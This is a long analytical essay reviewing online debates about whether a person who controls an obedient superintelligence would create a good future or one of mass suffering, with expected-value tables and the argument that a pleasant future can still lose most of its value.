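Habryka answered that a ruler might want some people to terrorise, but probably wouldn't be *scope-sensitive* about it, which would mean valuing twice as many victims about twice as much. He added that the ideal victim for such a ruler might be a mind built to cower convincingly, without much capacity to suffer. He said neither argument was enormously strong, but together they made him more than 90% confident about Putin in particular.

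The second answer fails if the ruler wants his victims to really suffer. Another commenter argued that people who enjoy torture would find beauty and richness in it, and would want to explore new kinds of cruelty across the universe, just as nobody who loves art would be content with the art that already exists on Earth. Habryka agreed that an active taste for torture would be a much harder problem for his argument. He thinks it is extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states, and that most reports of it come from propaganda. He put the probability that Putin has it at about 3%.

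Others thought Habryka was explaining away too much. One commenter pointed to prosecutions of people who blackmail children online into harming themselves and tell each other how much they enjoy it. Habryka had argued that traits like psychopathy come in degrees, and he doubted that anyone had no concern for anybody. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this was not reassuring, because the same scale runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's pain.

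### Hatred that protects itself

A ruler might hate people for religious or ideological reasons and want, for example, unbelievers to burn in hell. Habryka expects nearly everyone to give up the beliefs behind such hatred once they know everything there is to know, because people generally prefer true beliefs to false ones. Ruthenis answered that a zealot may want hell because he thinks it is just, whether or not God commands it, so he would still want it after learning that there is no God. Another commenter added that a man with a superintelligence is more or less a god. If he has always believed that a god may send people to hell, he can conclude that he may do it too.

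Hatred can also be compulsive. One commenter described a ruler so obsessed with Bob that Bob's pain never satisfies him. He inflicts the worst pain possible but is furious that Bob isn't suffering more, so he makes another Bob to hurt. Each copy relieves him only for a moment, so he never stops. Such a ruler could make trillions of copies without holding any unusual philosophical views.

Habryka thought such hatred looked like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse if they reflected on it. The commenter agreed that some people would be glad to be rid of it. But a man who hated Bob this much might correctly foresee that reflection would lead him to let Bob go, and arrange the reflection so that it couldn't. This is a serious problem for Habryka, and intelligence doesn't solve it, because the better the man can predict where his thinking would lead, the more easily he can block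 it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, rather than about psychology. One commenter would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. Habryka asked another commenter with a similar view to imagine a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, which most people would accept. The second commenter objected that Habryka was treating endless torture as a long series of brief episodes, and assuming that one person's happiness can make up for another person's agony.

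If the risk of a torturer's universe is 3%, the gamble on Putin breaks even when that universe is about 32 times as bad as a good one is good. Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would probably take the gamble, but someone who thinks the worst suffering matters a hundred times as much as the greatest happiness would refuse it, even if they agreed with Habryka on every fact about human nature.

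### A Hitler who learns things in the wrong order

A longer reply, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, argued that Habryka had said too little about how extrapolation would work, and that the result might depend on the order in which someone gains knowledge and the power to change himself.

The author imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, and the power to change himself, in either order. If he gets the knowledge first, he discovers that the things he blamed on the Jews had other causes. He is embarrassed, gives up antisemitism, and erases everyone's memory of it. If he gets the power to change himself first, he realises that his values might drift and that he could accidentally become more like the people he hates. So he gives himself blond hair and blue eyes, and fixes Nazi ideals in his mind so that no later discovery can change them.

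Arbital's definition lists both knowledge and self-modification as conditions, without putting them in order. According to the reply, the seemingly obvious choice of starting with knowledge has a problem, because a man with perfect knowledge and ordinary biases might explain away whatever he didn't like. He would need to reason better before he learned everything, and improving his reasoning is already a form of self-modification.

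One commenter thought the second Hitler was making an elementary mistake. If he hated Jews because he believed they were conspiring against Germany, the hatred was a means to an end, and making it a permanent goal could only get in the way of that end. The author answered that the pleasure of feeling superior might remain after the original reasons were gone. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this. His 2004 proposal uses the word "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes could come out in several ways, and the system is meant to look at all of them and act where they agree. That would stop it from acting on whichever version of Hitler it happened to extrapolate first. But it doesn't settle how much weight each version should get, and a ruler extrapolating his own wishes wouldn't have to follow Yudkowsky's rules.

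The reply's other disagreement with Habryka is about how many people would remain cruel once they were secure. Its author calls people "CEV-nice" if they would end up as benevolent gods, perhaps after committing a few atrocities. "CEV-monsters" would go on hurting people even when they felt secure and had no strategic reason to. Habryka thinks monsters are very rare, and the author agrees that if so, Putin probably isn't one. But the author guesses that between 5% and 50% of people are monsters, and that they are even more common among the powerful, because anyone rising to power sometimes has to choose between hurting someone and giving up a chance at more power.

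These guesses can be made comparable. If a trait occurs only among the worst tenth of people, a random member of that tenth is ten times as likely to have it as a random member of the whole population. If Putin is treated as a random member of that tenth, Habryka's 3% for him is consistent with about one person in 300 having the trait.

| Whose guess | Trait | Share of all people | Chance that a ruler has it |
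|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | An active taste for torture | About 0.3% (implied) | 3%, for Putin |
| Herd | Sadistic towards most sentient beings | Less than 1% | 1–10% |
| The May reply | Values suffering for its own sake | 5–50% | 50% or more (implied) |

All three can agree on how strongly politics selects for cruelty and still disagree completely about the ruler, because they start from different views of people in general. Nobody in the exchange had measured what share of people have the traits in the table. Those traits also differ slightly, which may explain part of the gap. One commenter found it believable that 5–50% of people would take revenge on particular enemies, or on a whole class of them, but thought that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection. If that is right, many of the people the author counts as monsters are people Habryka has already allowed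 for, with their Bobs on the old Earth.

Another commenter questioned whether competition for power favours sadists at all. Rising to power may require a willingness to hurt people, which is different from enjoying it. Baseball players have to run, but people who love running don't dominate baseball; they take up athletics or soccer. A sadist would also put effort into hurting rivals that he could have put into beating them, and would find it harder to make allies. The author replied that people try harder to win prizes they want more. Both effects seem real, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

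The author adds a third type, the "CEV-insane", who would use godlike power to destroy things that even they value. Someone who believes that death gives life meaning might make everybody mortal and of average intelligence. A Buddhist who thinks that life is suffering might decide to end all life, and an environmental fanatic might conclude that intelligence itself is the problem. Others might make a mistake while changing themselves and lose something essential while keeping their power. None of these people needs to be cruel, and some would be acting out of compassion, so you can't estimate how common they are by counting sadists.

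The author thinks character tends to reinforce itself. Good people want to stay good and might make themselves better if they had the tools, while people who don't care about others see no reason to start. So the author would rather extrapolate a group than an individual. The good members might choose something good for everyone, and the uncaring ones might go along with it as long as they were left alone.

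### Why Herd thinks safety improves people

Herd disagrees with that view of character. He expects uncaring people to come to care without deciding to, because their circumstances have changed.

Herd's argument has two premises. The first is that people's character depends on their circumstances far more than we usually think, and keeps changing throughout their lives. The second is that the controller of an obedient superintelligence would live in safer circumstances than any human ever has. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies." He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together in the past, but blames this on competing for power rather than having it.

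Conrad now has to worry about other hotel owners who want his customers and some of his own managers who want his job. If he ruled a country, losing power might mean torture and death for him and his family, as it did for many kings. Even the most successful rulers in history grew old and died. If he controlled a superintelligence, no rival could hurt him and his machines could cure whatever would have killed him, so his old habits of suspicion would no longer be useful.

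He also gets better information. Courtiers flatter rulers out of fear or because they want something. Herd thinks a superintelligence would be honest unless the ruler ordered it to flatter him, and that a ruler who gave that order would remember doing so. Conrad will still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd expects him to ask the superintelligence whether they have a point. Whether a ruler would ask, and keep asking, is a large separate question.

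Finally, kindness no longer requires any sacrifice. Herd thinks most people would rather be a great hero for eternity than a great villain if both were equally easy. He imagines a ruler called Sam might make everyone celebrate Samday every week and Samfest every year, for a decade or a millennium, but he expects the festival to have good games and food. He thinks most rulers would eventually let others live freely and well while keeping a lot of resources for their own pet projects.

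Herd uses "purifies" in two senses. Sometimes he means that a mildly decent person becomes a better one, and elsewhere he means that a ruler's beliefs and values become more consistent with each other. He says that greater consistency is very good if the beliefs and values sum to something good, and very bad if they sum to something others would hate. In this second sense, a kind ruler becomes kinder over time, but a cruel one might become more thoroughly cruel. The ruler's starting character then matters a great deal, although Herd's central claim is that a ruler's values on the first day are unlikely to determine the long-term result.

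The two senses fit together only if nearly everyone starts out basically good, and Herd believes they do. He calls someone "basically good" if they wish others well more than they wish them ill, and he thinks this is true of the vast majority of people, including most of those psychologists would label psychopaths. He also thinks the powerful are modestly worse than average, which he considers a reason for worry but not despair.

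### His estimates

Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99%, which includes a substantial chance of something near the best possible. He gives very bad outcomes a 1–10% chance, mostly from rulers who are extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy. He stresses that he is very uncertain and that he found almost no earlier analysis to build on.

The two ranges add up to 100%, which leaves almost nothing for mediocre futures. Herd does think stable mediocrity is unlikely. He asks whether anyone can really picture a ruler who never changes his mind and keeps a universe of suburbs or corporate boardrooms, or an unchanging Earth beneath an empty sky. A critic in the comments found this a bit like a Christian being unable to imagine people choosing a godless life and never trying worship. A ruler might get bored of suburbs, but he wouldn't necessarily move on to something Herd would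 like.

Herd himself lists several dangers besides sadism. A basically good ruler might fail to recognise that some AIs are conscious, and never correct the mistake. He might want something strange, such as an empty universe for the sake of solitude. He might demand adulation, or erase cultures and their history. Herd thinks most of these dangers would fade or be small enough to accept in exchange for a near-utopia. The mistake about AIs seems harder to dismiss. A ruler could make it without any ill will, and if most future minds are digital, the harm could outweigh everything he does for humans.

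The estimates are also mainly about the eventual outcome. Herd accepts that the transition might be bad, and he doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries. Even so, the man who insulted Conrad could wait a very long time for the grudge to fade. People now alive would face the ruler as he is when he takes over, just after whatever struggle brought him to power. If they survive his early years and live for thousands more, those years may turn out to be a small part of their lives, but his later improvement will not help anyone he has already killed.

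### Ten rounds of drafts

Herd developed the argument in a debate with cousin_it, who expects such a ruler to abuse people. They exchanged written statements in private, and each revised his own to make it stronger against the other's. They repeated this for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both were content to stop. They still disagreed when they published their final statements. Herd's statement had grown so long that the joint post contains only his overview, and he published the full version separately.

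One advantage of the method over an ordinary comment thread is that neither writer could win a point by catching the other in a careless phrase, because the other could fix it in the next draft. Readers also see each case after its writer has had time to consider the best objections. But they don't see which objections led to which changes, or whether a writer dropped an argument because it had failed.

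Herd later concluded that the two of them had mostly been making separate points. cousin_it was warning against putting an elite in charge of powerful AI, and Herd was warning against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world. These warnings are compatible, and both writers would rather that nobody built a superintelligence yet, or that somebody built a value-aligned one. They still disagree about how dangerous a single controller would be, partly for a reason that emerged only in the comments. Herd assumes post-scarcity, so that even a ruler's scraps would make everyone rich. cousin_it doubts that post-scarcity would arrive, because rival powers can use up any amount of resources competing with each other.

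### An ideal ruler and a real one

Habryka and Herd reach similar conclusions about different people. Habryka's Putin is an idealised figure who knows everything and has considered every argument. In the post, Habryka doesn't predict that the real Putin would go through any such process. When a commenter said that Putin in power would probably lead to something much dumber than his extrapolated volition, Habryka agreed that this was true of most worlds in which Putin ends up in charge, but he was writing about a world where Putin has an aligned and very capable AI to keep him from making dumb mistakes.

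Herd's ruler never has to ask for any extrapolation. He only has to go on living, stay safe, and leave himself free to change his mind. This condition is weaker in that he can meet it without any interest in philosophy, but stronger in that everything depends on what actually happens to him over the years. A commenter under the May reply described how he could go wrong through small changes to himself. He might make himself slightly harder to blackmail, then slightly readier to sacrifice a few people for the greater good, and each change would look reasonable to the man he had become by then. After a million such changes, he would be a psychopath who approved of being one. Herd answered that an honest superintelligence would help the ruler foresee and avoid such dangers.

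Habryka's claim has no definite meaning if nobody can define extrapolation precisely, but that problem hardly affects Herd's. Herd's argument depends on security making people kinder, so it fails if security makes them lazy or cruel instead. Habryka could still say in that case that a wiser Putin would want something better. Both arguments need the ruler to start with at least some goodwill.

Herd later retreated to a simpler position that requires fewer assumptions than either. Replying to a critic who doubted that a comfortable ruler would pursue moral growth, he wrote that he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. He thinks the average person's values, applied with great power and intelligence, would already produce good things for people, because most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others. The ruler would only have to tell his machine to make life better for people,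 in as much or as little detail as he liked, and wouldn't have to care about consistency or philosophy.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that secure power makes people better, but it is easier to defend as a fallback. It requires only the faint goodwill that made Conrad generous in the arithmetic of abundance. It also has the same gap, because Herd allows that a ruler may bear grudges against whole types of people or minds. Without moral growth, there is no reason to expect those grudges to fade. Herd wrote that even if he is right about most people, exceptions are more common among the powerful, and he doesn't want anyone to build an obedient superintelligence because of his argument.

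## The argument that great power over others leads to abuse even amid plenty

Herd's simplest case for optimism needs only a ruler with slightly more goodwill than ill will. cousin_it had attacked this kind of argument in forum comments before their debate. He wrote that the powerful still need everybody else as workers and soldiers, but once machines do that work, most people will have only charity to rely on. He doesn't deny that powerful people feel charitable, but he says they have other mild urges too: "The urge to lord it over others will also be there." He expects a huge gap in power to produce more abuse than generosity.

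When money and time are short, those two urges compete. If Conrad has one free evening, he can help at a shelter or stay at the hotel and make his staff miserable, and the stronger urge wins. With a superintelligence, he can house eight billion people and still keep a court where everyone has to grovel. Subtracting a ruler's ill will from his goodwill is therefore a poor guide to how each person will live, because Conrad's total could be well above zero without the people at his court being any better off. Herd makes this subtraction again in a comment under *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, the May reply to Habryka.

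cousin_it hasn't shown that the abuse would be larger than the charity, though. Conrad can tell his machines to feed everybody and then forget about it, while humiliating people in person takes up his time. If he gave each victim an hour, sixteen hours a day, he would get through fewer than 6,000 a year. To mistreat billions, he has to enjoy humiliations he never sees, perhaps by ordering every citizen to kneel at noon. So a great deal depends on what exactly he enjoys.

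### The size of the gap

In the debate, cousin_it argues from history that subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more absolute and less accountable power. His example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Conrad is similarly charming to his bank manager and vile to the night porter. cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power.

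Comparing one man's behavior in different situations rules out the explanation that some rulers are worse people than others, but he may still have abused people for profit. Herd replies in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that Leopold wanted rubber, and that every historical case he has come across had mainly practical motives. He says even the Russian nobles who abused their serfs were mostly greedy or afraid of ruin, and few were sadists. A ruler whose machines make everything would have no such reason to hurt anyone.

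A critic in the comments objected that nearly everyone has sexual desires and chances to rob weaker people, and that what makes someone evil is being willing to hurt others for a small pleasure or profit. Herd answered that profit would no longer be a motive, but abundance doesn't remove the pleasure. In the debate thread, Herd added that an emperor who wasn't highly sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. That is probably true of many men. But Conrad may want one particular woman who doesn't want him, and his machines can't obtain her consent without altering her mind.

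Herd has better evidence against the claim that the gap in power is the main cause of abuse. Parents have almost complete power over small children, and owners over their pets, yet most of them are kind, so a large gap in power isn't enough to cause abuse. Humans have just as much power over pigs as over dogs, but many people who pamper dogs also eat factory-farmed pigs. The dogs are treated better because people are fond of them.

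### Favourites, creeds and luck

cousin_it also considers an overlord so rich that he can easily spare some territory for his favourite creatures, and asks why those creatures would be us, "with all our imperfections". The overlord could create new ones, or select some of us and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him. Conrad, for example, could have his machines design guests who never complain. Humans did something similar with wolves by breeding the friendlier ones into dogs, and there are now hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves.

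However, he wouldn't need to get rid of existing people to make room for new ones. There is enough for both, so even a trace of goodwill towards existing people would protect them. They would be in danger if he felt nothing for them, or if they irritated him.

cousin_it then supposes that we are lucky and the overlord wants to do good to all of us. If he has an ideology or a religion, he can impose it. cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the creation of a New Soviet Man. Here more concern can make things worse. A ruler who doesn't care about your soul will leave it alone, but one who cares deeply may never stop trying to save it.

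An exchange under the debate shows how abuse could begin with mild measures. One reader said that a world run by good people would have no torture, only "incentives" for bad people to improve, and that if those made someone's life hell, that would be the person's own free choice. Herd replied that the incentives needn't be negative, since better behaviour could bring more enjoyment. He then doubted that anyone should design incentives to change people at all, and suggested warning labels for those who weren't safe to be around. The reader thought Herd had already begun to make the idea sound acceptable.

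The last part of the argument is that how people are treated would depend on luck. When someone asked cousin_it whether the kinder members of a powerful class might set up sanctuaries for everyone else, he asked why all the powerless would end up there rather than under someone less altruistic. If ten owners are drawn at random from a pool in which half the people are kind, at least one will almost certainly be kind, but at least one will almost certainly not be, and his subjects can't leave unless he lets them. With a single controller, there is no sanctuary to reach if he turns out to be unkind.

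### What each motive would do with unlimited means

Most of the argument about generosity concerns how much a ruler cares about others. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* treats whether his concern is positive or negative as the more important question. Plain selfishness may leave the future less good than it could have been, but malevolent people and fanatics can put a positive value on harm, so they would work to bring it about. In Conrad's formula, a selfish ruler gives others a weight of zero, while a malevolent or fanatical one can give them a negative weight. A small change in a positive weight alters how many stars you get, but a negative weight means that he uses his machines against you.

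An indifferent ruler gives no weight to others' welfare. He wouldn't hurt people for its own sake, but he would clear them off land he wanted, and he wouldn't check whether his digital workers suffered. One commenter under *Two sources* suggested that painful stimuli might turn out to be the most effective way to keep AIs obedient. An indifferent ruler would readily use them, but he would also give them up for a small payment. Altruists who owned something could compensate him for using slightly less efficient methods, and both sides would gain. This works only if somebody else has something he wants, which is not the case when a single controller owns everything.

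A domineering ruler wants other people to submit. He needs them alive and aware of their position, though not necessarily in pain, and he may house them very well. Abundance can't solve their problem, because they lack the freedom to refuse him. In a comment on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, one reader described acquaintances who had won scholarships for "leadership potential" and who loved crushing other people's wills. They boasted of being cold-blooded killers in business and in amateur sport. This is an anecdote about a few ambitious people, but they are the sort who seek power.

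Another commenter hoped that such people want only the *feeling* of power. He distinguished things people would stop wanting if they no longer enjoyed them, such as watching films, from things they would still want, such as looking after their children. If domination is like watching films, machines could give Conrad the feeling without any victims. Habryka, though the optimist in this discussion, doubted that most people would accept a pleasant feeling in place of the real thing. The commenter said he wasn't confident enough in his theory to risk the world on it.

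Herd thinks that forced admiration would lose much of its appeal. That seems right for a ruler who wants people to like him, but the force is part of the appeal for one who wants people to obey him against their will.

Ideological cruelty differs from both because the ruler believes his victims deserve to suffer, and he may take no pleasure in it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. Most people think wrongdoers deserve some punishment, but they usually want to punish only a few serious offenders, and not for ever. Fanatics may want to punish many more people, and to do so for ever.

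The essay draws on a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion in the analysis. Respondents were counted as worrying only if they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever. They also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and to say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can't be the whole explanation, since most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics.

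These figures need a lot of caution because the questions were abstract, many participants contradicted themselves, translation may have changed the meaning, and people who take online surveys for money often rush through them. The authors hope that few participants would act on their answers. Normally that would be a safe assumption, because building a hell would take a lifetime of work and thousands of willing helpers. But someone who controls an obedient superintelligence could order one in a single sentence, with about as little effort as it took to answer the survey question.

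The survey also bears on Habryka's reply that a ruler can torment all his personal enemies and still leave billions of worlds in peace. A ruler has few personal enemies because he can only meet so many people, but an ideology can condemn millions he has never met. A quarter of the participants said that 7% or more of humanity deserved unbearable pain for ever, which would be at least 560 million people. A ruler who thought unbelief itself was the crime could condemn most of the species. The number of victims stays fixed if he punishes only people who already exist, but it can grow with the population if he also punishes unbelievers in each new generation.

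A sadist wants the suffering itself, so he needs no grudge against his victims or belief that they deserve it. A commenter under Habryka's post gave the example of people who post flashing images on forums for epileptics because they find it funny to cause seizures. The commenter could imagine someone like that making a trillion copies of Bob to torture, simply because nothing could be more cartoonishly evil. Habryka's point about personal hatred doesn't apply to someone who has nothing against Bob, so the only reply he has left is that such people are rare.

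*Two sources* accepts that some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could. Others approve of their urges and see empathy as weakness. A good adviser might help a ruler get rid of an unwanted urge in their first conversation, but a ruler who approves of his urges could keep them for life.

Herd says that an all-powerful ruler's treatment of his subjects would depend entirely on his preferences. The essay on fanaticism makes the same prediction for any civilisation with mature technology, because hunger, disease and accidents would fade and most of the remaining harm would be intentional. Althaus, who writes about fanaticism, adds that people may then disagree less about how to create jobs and more about ultimate values, and that contests over status could become more common. If they are right, removing the practical motives for cruelty makes the other motives more important,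 and Herd's reply helps only to the extent that those other motives are rare and weak.

### Why a small chance of the worst outcome matters

In his earlier comments, cousin_it ranked five futures from best to worst: a fairly equal distribution of power; moral AIs; obedient AIs serving companies, governments and rich individuals; human extinction; and s-risks. He expected most people to be treated badly in the third. One reader replied that the third future belongs at the bottom, because rule by people with obedient AIs is an s-risk by default. The reader argued that tyrants now kill people who threaten them, but a tyrant with nothing to fear might find killing people boring or unsatisfying.

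The suffering in an s-risk can be a by-product, as it would be under a ruler who never asked whether his workers were in pain, or it can be intentional. Cruelty in the past was limited because victims died, torturers got tired, and prisons needed guards and food. Digital minds would remove most of those limits. If each mind ran on 100 watts, a ruler could power nearly four million billion minds, more than thirty thousand times the number of people who have ever lived, with a billionth of the Sun's output, which he would never miss.

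A simple calculation shows how such a possibility affects the gamble on a ruler. Count a good outcome as +1, extinction as 0 and a very bad outcome as −k. If the chance of the very bad outcome is p, and the good one happens otherwise, the expected value is

(1 − p) − pk

This is zero when k = (1 − p) / p, which gives the earlier break-even figures of 9 for a 10% risk and 99 for a 1% risk.

| Chance of the very bad outcome | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
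|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 | −99.10 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |

Herd's estimate covers the top two rows of the table. If k is 1, replacing a ruler who carries a 10% risk with one who carries a 0.1% risk raises the expected value by about a fifth of a good future. If k is 1,000, the same replacement raises it by about 99 good futures. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes can therefore think the choice of ruler matters enormously, even if they agree that nearly all candidates would be fine.

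The formula applies to shares of the universe as well as to probabilities, provided value grows in proportion to resources. If fanatics fill a share p with suffering while everyone else lives well in the rest, the total is again (1 − p) − pk. The essay on fanaticism warns that fanatics with only 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. At k = 99, the suffering in that 1% would cancel out everything good in the other 99%.

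Yudkowsky draws a related conclusion in a note on Arbital, crediting the writer Thomas Cederborg. The note discusses Bostrom's proposal that delegates for different people bargain over the future, with a random person becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, the rest would create a heaven, and the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to everybody else, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. A few malevolent people could therefore take the entire future without becoming dictator. Yudkowsky considers this a sufficient reason not to use such a lottery as the fallback.

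### Whether k has a limit

k depends on two things: how much suffering the bad outcome contains, and how much that suffering counts against happiness. People with *symmetric* moral views count equally intense suffering and happiness the same, and they have an argument for a fairly low k. A torturer has no more matter and energy to work with than a benevolent ruler. If engineers could design minds to feel joy as intensely, watt for watt, as other minds feel pain, the worst possible universe would be about as bad as the best one is good, and k would be about 1.

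Today, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, and few people would accept an hour of torture for an hour of bliss. Evolution may explain this. An animal can recover from missing a meal but not from being eaten, so pain had to be more urgent than pleasure. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, but they might not be able to remove it, and nobody knows how intense either feeling could become in a mind designed for it.

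If k is 1 on this argument, it is 1 only when the good outcome is the best possible one. Conrad's good outcome is a single pleasant galaxy, with 20 billion others left empty. If his bad outcome were suffering in every galaxy he could reach, k could be 20 billion on a symmetric view. The bad outcome could also be as small as a private dungeon on one planet, and k would then be far below 1 if billions of other planets were happy. Because k can vary this much, any estimate of the risk should also give the size of the disaster it refers to.

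Habryka's example of a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years provides another limit, but a very loose one. Someone who accepts that life must think a second of torture is less than about three trillion times as bad as a second of wonderful life is good. Almost any k in the table is compatible with that.

People with *suffering-focused* views give priority to preventing suffering, and some of them hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst kinds. For them, k has no upper limit and any chance of the very bad outcome is too much, so even Ruth is too great a risk. They still have a clear reason to prefer her to Conrad, because she is less likely to cause such an outcome.

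Someone unsure which view is right might average the two values of k, weighted by confidence. With 90% confidence that k is 1 and 10% that it is 1,000, the average is about 101, just enough for a 1% risk to cancel the good. Nearly all of that figure comes from the view the person thinks unlikely. Many philosophers doubt that this averaging makes sense, because the two views share no common unit, but the example shows that it is hard to dismiss a large k just by being fairly confident that it is wrong.

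The suffering-focused commenter who would rather have no future than a paradise with one endlessly tortured person was less absolute about people who already exist. He wrote that their goals matter in a way that those of merely possible people don't, and that it wasn't for him to decide which risks they should take. He could accept the gamble if humanity as a whole would choose it from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing who would be among the victims. He especially wanted people to be able to opt out, for example by refusing to have their minds uploaded to a computer, where a bad situation might have no natural end. A ruler who seizes control of a superintelligence lets people neither decide together on the gamble nor opt out of it, and any minds he might create to hurt could not have refused beforehand.

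## The argument that a pleasant future can still lose most of its value

Suppose the gamble on Conrad succeeds. He builds no dungeons, his grudges fade, and everyone alive gets a long and happy life. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a future could still fall far short of what humanity could have achieved, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

### How a gamble measures a future

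On Forethought's scale, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. The best feasible future is roughly as good as the best outcome we would see if history were rerun from today 10,000 times, so it need not be perfect. A future is mostly great if it scores at least 0.5, and near-best, or a *eutopia*, if it scores at least 0.9.

Gambles define the scores between 0 and 1. If Conrad's galaxy is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction soon, it scores 0.1. In general, a future's score is the probability p of the best feasible future that makes this kind of gamble exactly as good as that future. This gives "twice as good" a definite meaning for whole futures. A score of 0.5 is not a special threshold, and going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

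Under this definition, anyone who scores a pleasant future below 0.5 must think that a coin toss between the best feasible future and everyone's death would be better. Forethought accepts this. If Forethought is right, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many truly wonderful futures. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, adds that you can hope for a gamble and still think it wrong to take, because other people's lives are at stake.

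The scale works only for people who can rank every pair of futures and gambles consistently. Someone might think Ruth's world and Conrad's are too different to compare, so that neither is better and they aren't equal. Moorhouse and MacAskill set this view aside without calling it unreasonable.

### What could be wrong with a utopia

Forethought then describe a future that many people would gladly settle for, which they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and join whichever culture suits them. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Conrad could pay for all this with a small fraction of his wealth. A person with what Forethought call an "easygoing liberalism" would say that this future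 is at least mostly great, because people can live as they want.

History gives one reason for doubt. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women, savage punishments or some mixture of these. These wrongs came from people's beliefs rather than from shortages, and often even the victims didn't see what was wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year, which Forethought thinks may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views object to other things. Opponents of abortion, for example, see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Most of these critics think something is enormously wrong with the world, though they disagree about what it is.

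Abundance would fix some of this, since even a ruler who barely cares about animals could afford to close the farms. But it wouldn't fix mistakes that people make for reasons other than money, and Forethought lists many that a common-sense utopia could contain.

A pleasant future could lose most of its value by being too small. Its inhabitants, like the people in Conrad's galaxy, would have no reason to miss the stars they never settled.

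A ruler who wants to fill the galaxy still has to decide how many people should live there and how well off each should be. Suppose Conrad's resources can support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it favors the larger population, with a total of 1 trillion against 100 billion. A *critical-level view* subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a life below the threshold makes the world worse. If the threshold is 5, the smaller population has a value of 95 billion and the larger one has a value of minus 4 trillion, which is worse than an empty galaxy.

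Digital minds may far outnumber biological ones, so mistakes in how we treat them could outweigh everything else. If people own them as they now own software, the minds might be content and still be much worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, switching them off could be a vast catastrophe. Giving them full rights is also risky, because they could multiply until they had most of the votes. If human values matter especially, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear.

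People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only conscious experience counts. Others add goods such as knowledge and friendship, and some think wellbeing means getting what you want. Today the disagreement makes little practical difference, because health, money and education help on any of these accounts. But an advanced civilisation could build minds that feel constant bliss but have no friends, never learn anything and never choose anything. A hedonist might call a universe of them ideal, while someone who values friendship and knowledge might think it had lost almost all of its potential value.

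Then somebody has to decide who gets the stars. The first settlers might claim nearly everything humanity will ever be able to reach, perhaps within decades. If the rule is first come, first served, a few people who rush to claim territory could own most of it. If everyone gets an equal share and can't easily trade, much of it will go to people who have no use for it. Some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, would rather leave nearly all of it untouched, so they would approve of Conrad's empty universe, though for reasons he hasn't considered.

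A ruler's impatience could do as much damage. If he discounts the future by 2% a year, he values a good day a thousand years from now at one 400-millionth of a good day today. He would use up resources early that could have supported far more life later. He might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or lock in his present opinions before examining them. Forethought also warn that too much fear of moral mistakes can make a society overbearing and paranoid. Often no choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view, so Ruth's kindness isn't enough to protect her from these errors.

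### When one mistake multiplies through everything

How much would one such mistake matter? Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If each factor scores between 0 and 1,

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N

A future with ten factors at 0.9 each scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is below the mostly-great line. Ten equal factors would each have to be about 0.93 to reach it. One very low score reduces the product far more. MacAskill gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

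Suppose Ruth and Conrad are equally kind to everyone alive and each score 0.9 on nine of the ten factors. On the tenth, the treatment of digital minds, Ruth scores 0.9 and Conrad 0.1. Multiplying the scores gives her future a value of 0.35 and his 0.039, so hers is nine times as good, although no human in either world could tell the difference from their own life. This result depends heavily on whether multiplying is right. If the factors were added instead, with equal weights, Ruth would score 0.90 and Conrad 0.82, and the choice between them would hardly matter.

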